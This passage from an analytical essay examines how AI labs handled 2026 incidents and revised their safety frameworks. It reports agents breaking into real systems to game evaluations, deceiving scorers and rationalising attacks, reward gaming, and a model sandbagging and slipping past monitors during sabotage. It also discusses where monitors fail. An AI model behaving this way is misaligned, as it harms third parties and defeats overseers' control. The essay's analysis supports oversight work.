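OpenAI responded much more strongly after 20 July than it had earlier in the month. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research that involved executing code or reaching the internet, then let projects restart one at a time. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

More surprisingly, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller projects were still on hold. The company also began monitoring far more of its models' reasoning and actions, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

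Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused parts of its AI development over safety before. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its safety framework required a pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that when OpenAI first disclosed a pause in early August, it gave Astra as the reason. So we can't tell how much it would have paused for the break-in alone.

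The word "pause" also overstates what OpenAI did. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the pause covered one kind of training for one group of models, plus the delayed run. OpenAI kept training and testing other models throughout.

#### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and left them connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing before release.

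Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside partners and, briefly, its own. It also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI laboratories to reveal such a pause. Most of the training had restarted by 31 August, though some tasks were still waiting for human review or better monitoring.

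Roughly 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that Anthropic says began in early April, before the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported the move together with the pauses, which can make it look like a response to those incidents. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The earlier date makes the move better evidence of a company acting on a danger it had foreseen. But Anthropic's effort missed tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

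Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January 2026, which nobody noticed until August. The company's later assessment added it as a fourth incident. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. The four incidents took place in seven test runs. If a company reviewed a random 5% of its records, it would have about a 70% chance (0.95^7) of missing all seven. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, but it used Claude for part of the search, and Claude may have shared some blind spots with the models under review.

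In the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour. In July it had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. But when researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model had been reasoning towards the conclusion that let it carry on. The first explanation was more comforting, and an organisation that wanted only to protect its reputation could have kept it.

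### Astra and the second pause

OpenAI held Astra back only briefly. Its *Security* news page lists a post dated 1 September about Astra's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and it released the model that month. By then Artificial Analysis rated Astra level with Anthropic's best public model, so OpenAI had kept its place at the frontier despite the pause.

On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that an outside evaluator might consider problematic. OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website and leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The total may overstate the problem, because it came from anonymous sources, includes failed attempts, and covers some tests in which people were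 trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have hurt anyone.

Mills also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models again. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the immediate cause was that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Training restarted on 1 October without any internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days, so it must have begun about 20 September, almost a week before the public heard of it.

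OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and another in a data-compression tool that many other organisations use. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a summary of its safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools.

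### Whether catching the models made developers slow down

In a 2024 post, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would make its developers slow down. The events of 2026 come closer to testing this than any earlier events.

These events are an imperfect test. The agents escaped their environment to score higher on an evaluation, and nothing published so far suggests that escape was itself their goal. Developers might be more frightened by a model trying to copy itself to safety, and respond more strongly. OpenAI was also worried about Astra at the time.

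OpenAI's staff caught agents getting around their restrictions in late May and again on 27 June, but the company did not slow down. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about these incidents. It stopped training only after the agents had harmed another business and the break-in had become public.

Anthropic's record is more encouraging. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version of the model. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put them back only after fixing them. Neither decision followed a public scandal. The warning signs were milder than an escape, and the first decision set training back only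 three days, but both decisions show that a frontier laboratory can act on a warning before anyone gets hurt.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and each covered only some of its training. By comparison, American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash. Those crashes gave regulators much stronger reasons to wait, and a software company can test a fix much faster than an aircraft maker can. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped altogether, as Axios observed, and OpenAI released a more capable model within two months of the break-in.

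### Two readings of the same events

A critic could say that OpenAI ignored its warnings, stopped briefly once the story was public, and then resumed work. A defender could say that it made a mistake, disclosed it, faced the consequences and changed. Much of the evidence fits both accounts, including some that people often cite in support of only one.

OpenAI's quick disclosure fits both accounts. The company told the public within two days of the alert, which may reflect openness, but it could hardly have kept quiet for long. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. The two-week pause also fits both accounts, because OpenAI's own rules called for a pause over Astra anyway.

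The missed warnings also fit both accounts, since the defender accepts that OpenAI made a mistake. But only the critic's account fits the order in which OpenAI acted afterwards. The company released Astra before it had found out what its earlier agents had done. At the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the review of their activity had "not been as fast as we would have liked". By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that put understanding the problem first would have wanted most of that information before releasing a more capable model.

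The September configuration error also suggests that OpenAI resumed some work too early. It had spent August strengthening its research systems, and one of its models got onto the internet anyway. The error is weaker evidence, because even a careful company will make some configuration errors.

Other facts are hard to reconcile with the critic's account. In late May, staff saw agents using the internet without permission, but training continued. In September, OpenAI responded to a similar sign, a research model getting limited access to the internet, by stopping training of its most capable models for 11 days. Outside scrutiny may explain part of the change, since several state attorneys general had asked the company to keep its documents. But a company that was only waiting for the attention to fade would have had good reason to treat the September lapse as minor.

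The continuing costs also fit only the defender's account. A company can announce a two-week pause for show, but it has to keep paying for the additional monitoring long after press coverage has ended. OpenAI has also searched for incidents that most of the affected organisations might never have discovered, and each one it reports brings bad publicity.

The critic is right about OpenAI up to 19 July and partly right about September. The defender is mostly right about the rest. OpenAI did learn from the accident and change, but it had already failed to learn from at least two warnings.

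### If the first large failure were not survivable

The argument that a capable organisation would stop in time assumes that it will have time to correct course. OpenAI did have time, about six weeks between the late-May sighting and the break-in, including two weeks after the alert of 27 June. It could correct course in August only because Hugging Face, OpenAI and everyone else were still there. If the first large failure had been a catastrophe, the company would have had to do in May or June what it did in August to prevent it.

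This requires warnings that look enough like the later danger. The July agents were easy to notice because they crashed a service and wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, and a monitor that catches a known attack in old records may still miss a new one. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it, too, to classify the systems as simulated.

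Staff would also have to stop work without waiting for proof. Under OpenAI's new rule, people who receive the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened on 27 June. The costs usually favour such a rule. Suppose stopping a test costs $1 million and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-10-million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

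False alarms cost money, and people who are woken by them every night will also start to assume that the next alert is false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. A rule that favours stopping will work only if the alerts are accurate enough for people to keep taking them seriously.

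A decision to stop must also take effect quickly. OpenAI began shutting down the tests as soon as it had traced the activity to them. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 29 July they found another version still running and shut that down too. Nine days is tolerable when the harm is some stolen data, but it would be far too long if an agent could do irreversible damage in an afternoon. OpenAI is now building tools to halt such work across the company.

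Having several chances to stop helps less than one might hope. OpenAI missed three before the break-in, in late May, on 27 June and in early July. If each had given an independent 70% chance of a full stop, the probability of missing all three would have been 2.7%. At 30% each, it would have been about 34%. This suggests that the chance of stopping was low, or that the failures had a common cause, such as staff not yet imagining that separate agents might work together. However, this is only one case, and we know about it because OpenAI missed all three chances.

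Even if the failures were independent, a laboratory would have to stop at each warning at least 90% of the time to miss all three no more than once in 1,000 such cases. It would have to stop even more often if the failures had a common cause.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, goes further than the 30-minute rule. It argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then need a reason to proceed even when no alarm has sounded, which is necessary if the first failure would be unsurvivable. But OpenAI restarted training three days later on its own judgement. A spokesperson had told Mills that it would do so "only when we are confident" in the new safeguards, which left the decision to people who worked for the company that wanted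 to resume.

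## Whether AI companies can bind themselves, alone or together

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. A safety framework should settle part of that question in advance. It is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and when the developer will stop. People who write a stopping rule long before they need it can judge the danger more soberly than they would a week before a release, because no launch is at stake. But the rule only helps if the company still follows it when a release is near.

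### How a safety framework should work

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the company tests its models for it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company has to protect it better against theft and misuse. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve allow for revisions.

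OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities. If a model's capabilities are "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has complied.

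Both companies described the easier levels in detail and left the hardest ones largely blank. Anthropic (2026) says it did this deliberately, hoping to fill in the higher levels once it knew more about the models. OpenAI had not specified any safeguards for a Critical model. Nobody could have written good safeguards for these levels in 2023, but leaving them blank meant that both companies would have to set the conditions for going ahead when they were already under the pressure that a framework is meant to avoid.

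### What the companies changed

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause even if its rivals did not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

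Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy does contain two promises to delay. Both apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable":

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
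- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless, which is when a promise would be hardest to keep. In April Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, though it had always been free to do so. The July version still includes that sentence.

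The promise to match careful competitors puts in writing the offer from the example of a compelled step, where a head of research says by telephone that he or she will wait if two rivals will. The offer is real but hard to take up. If Anthropic had five such competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five could make one would be only about 33%. Two companies with the same clause could also each wait for the other to go first.

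In April 2025, OpenAI had also left itself room to change its safety requirements in response to rivals. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company "may adjust its own safety requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

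GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives a good reason for comparing models in this way: the absolute risk from a model is very hard to quantify. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose each company will release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. After ten such releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times what it was, even though every company has kept to its rule.

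#### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its models fell into a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials finished. Anthropic also thought that some of the safeguards for its higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

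Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for not doing so, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted much less criticism. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

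Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned commitments that others had relied on, including one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued for the change. In Karnofsky's 2023 story, A responds to a plea for caution by saying a less careful company would go ahead anyway. Karnofsky can reply that A also refused every measure that might have restrained the rivals, whereas Anthropic has asked governments for such measures, but Anthropic has still adopted A's argument against holding back alone.

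### Releasing a "Critical" model

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking under its framework. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it released the model two days later.

The rule had some effect, because the possible rating contributed to the first training pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the terms of the release. The company isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, and began testing models for misaligned behaviour before allowing their internal use. It also began monitoring all outside use of Astra that involves tools. These measures are substantial and expensive, but OpenAI had not written the standard for a Critical model in 2025, and it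 decided what would be enough when it already had a model to sell.

It found that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating, which makes the safety evidence harder to interpret. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

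OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may misbehave half as often, but the result would be the same if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests and the company's monitors examine actions as well as written reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the awkward finding, but nothing in its framework made that finding a reason to wait.

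### Whether revisions follow evidence or competition

Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from slipping standards by examining what prompts a company's revisions and which way they go. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information, and their thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalising deviance, their revisions should follow competitive events, and their rules should become more permissive and make more allowance for rivals.

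In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened, removed or moved 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite weakened, removed or moved 56, strengthened four and added 26.

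Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. In their own accounts of the changes, they failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access. In 2025 it made outside evaluation discretionary, but did not mention this in its list of twelve changes.

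These counts give a minor promise about paperwork the same weight as a promise to pause. Zhu also relied on Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Still, the overall direction is hard to dismiss. It fits the theory of slipping standards better than the theory of learning, although a company can drop a rule because it has learned the rule was pointless.

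The companies' stated reasons give a more mixed picture:

| Revision | Main change | Reason given | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Three months led to rushed testing | Experience, but Anthropic had just missed the old deadline by three days |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An allowance for careless rivals | More capable models, more frequent releases, and experience | Mostly competition |
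| Anthropic, February 2026 | No promise to pause alone | Rivals would carry on, and tests were ambiguous | Both |
| OpenAI, begun August 2026 | A full rewrite | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra | Safety evidence |

OpenAI's rewrite is the best example of a company learning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company explained the change by saying most of the old document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

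The timing of a revision alone cannot settle the question, because important events happen so often. If rivals released a major model every three weeks on average, at random times, a revision on any given day would have about a 49% chance of coming within two weeks after a release. A company may also have learned something true about its competitors, as Anthropic says it has.

#### Thresholds that move as models approach them

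A more revealing test may be whether a company loosens a rule shortly before its own models would trigger it. In May 2025, the same month it first activated one of its security standards, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats did not depend on theft. That may be correct, but the timing suggests that it narrowed the standard to make sure it could comply.

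Anthropic has changed its threshold for automating AI research more often. According to its list of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published a new definition, under which a model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April it specified that this meant progress in AI overall, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed steady, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

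Anthropic says that the threshold should detect the start of a dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration, and that this has been difficult to define. It had also begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for them to cross the threshold. However, a model counts as "highly capable" only once it crosses this threshold, so if models cross it later, Anthropic's promises to delay also take effect later.

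Feynman asked whether NASA had learned anything about cracked turbine blades that justified relaxing the limit on them. Anthropic had learned that its earlier wording was ambiguous, which is a reason to clarify a rule but does not show that exceeding the earlier limit would have been safe.

### Staff who object

If a company's rules are flexible, its employees may be best placed to notice when it bends them too far. Two well-known objectors left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly in trying to build AGI. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, left in May, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic.

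Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Members of Congress from both parties replied to Coxon's posts, whereas NASA's engineers had argued behind closed doors.

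Barkett and colleagues want to compare such accounts systematically, since independent accounts of the same decline would support their theory. But the accounts are not fully independent, because the people who leave read one another's posts, and satisfied employees rarely explain in public why they stayed. Resignations also change the organisation. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers think it is moving too fast and half of those 20 leave, the share of worried researchers falls from 20% to about 11% without anyone changing their mind, and the next decision will meet less resistance.

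The dismissals at OpenAI in October are harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it.

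Outsiders have not seen the evidence, so they cannot tell which account is right. Even if the researchers broke a reasonable rule, their dismissal could discourage others from speaking to evaluators, because a laboratory's staff will judge the risk of speaking up by what they think happened to their colleagues, whatever the company's policy is. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already made open disagreement harder.

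By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believed that the companies could not safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted to stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates. Nobody knows what share of the staff holds these views. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

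That reply is right, and it exposes a weakness in relying on release rules. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that companies often run models internally without the safeguards they use in public (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). If a company responds to its staff's fears by cancelling a release, the more dangerous internal use may continue.

### Slowing down together

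On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown now, so people could sign it without changing their own work.

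Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports the signatories' claim that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. The claim is too strong if it includes short delays, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 and remained at the frontier. It is much more plausible for a year-long delay, although nobody has tested whether a company could slow down alone for that long.

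In September, the companies' leaders also raised concerns about the pace of development. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In an essay on pacing, quoted by Hubinger, Dario Amodei warned that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Mills reports that Amodei repeated the point when Anthropic went public, a step that gave the company investors who expect it to grow.

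#### Antitrust law

AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would risk breaking American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

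The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce later asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

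Altman is right about much of the work, because antitrust law does not stop a company from adopting its own limits, publishing its test results or supporting a law that binds everyone. It mainly threatens private agreements between rivals. A government could remove that problem by setting the limits itself, but in September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

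#### Whether the companies want to be bound

If a company goes ahead only because its rivals would, it has a strong reason to support rules for everyone. AI companies have a mixed record of supporting such rules. In June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Altman said in July that OpenAI had talked to the White House about the need for pacing. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, including in Massachusetts. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark blames the companies for the race itself, because they did not push to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

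OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits of the kind that Pachocki proposed. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check. OpenAI and Anthropic left the same questions open in their own frameworks, and these will be harder to settle once several companies have models close to the limit.

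### Los Alamos after the German threat

A race can continue after the rival that justified it drops out, as the Manhattan Project shows. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there and left at the end of the year, but most of his colleagues stayed.

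Rotblat described why other scientists stayed on the project in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Rotblat wrote this four decades later, as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, so he may not have been entirely fair to the people who stayed. The war against Japan was a serious reason to continue, even for someone who had joined only because of Germany.

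The scientists had accepted the danger of the bomb because they believed they had no choice but to build it, and most of them carried on for other reasons when that was no longer true. This makes it hard to rely on anyone's word that they would stop if their rivals did. They may mean it, but by the time a rival stops, they may have years of work, a career and a nearly finished project to protect. Rotblat's example was also unlikely to persuade others to leave, because he agreed to tell colleagues that he was going out of concern for his wife in Poland.

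No leading AI company has dropped out, so these companies have not faced the same choice. Anthropic has at least stated in advance what it would do, by promising to delay if it has a clear lead.

### Announcing a danger and carrying on

People who say their work might kill everyone and then go back to it have seen the danger, so they are not sleepwalking into it. They resemble the leaders of 1914 as Clark describes them, who walked towards danger in calculated steps. Coxon thinks the people doing this AI work are gambling, but in most of their public statements the companies say they are compelled to continue.

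AI companies that warn about the dangers of AI can still sleepwalk into a particular disaster. OpenAI had warned about losing control of AI for years, yet on 27 June its on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. Small risks also add up over many releases, so people can believe the overall danger is large without finding any single decision to refuse.

The best argument for a careful AI company to keep competing is that the risk of catastrophe would be higher without it. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careless company leads the field and 10% if a careful one does. By competing, the careful company gains a 30% chance of taking the lead from the careless one, which cuts the overall risk by 3 percentage points. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, adding 2 points, it still lowers the risk by 1 point, so on these assumptions its staff would make the world more dangerous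 by resigning.

But every rival can make the same argument. Suppose three companies all reason this way, but only one is more careful than the company it fears. That company lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, while the three together raise it by 6 by making everyone hurry. The risk rises from 20% to 23%, although each company believed it was reducing it.

To some extent, safety arguments have already led people to found new AI companies, which added to the competition among them. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be better for it not to be Google, and they helped to found OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees who wanted a more safety-focused laboratory then founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI, also with a safety argument.

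The argument could still be right for one of them. A company that relies on it should be able to show outsiders that it is much more careful than whoever would replace it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade for existential safety and xAI a lower one. These grades give Anthropic and OpenAI some reason to stay ahead of xAI, but almost none to race each other.
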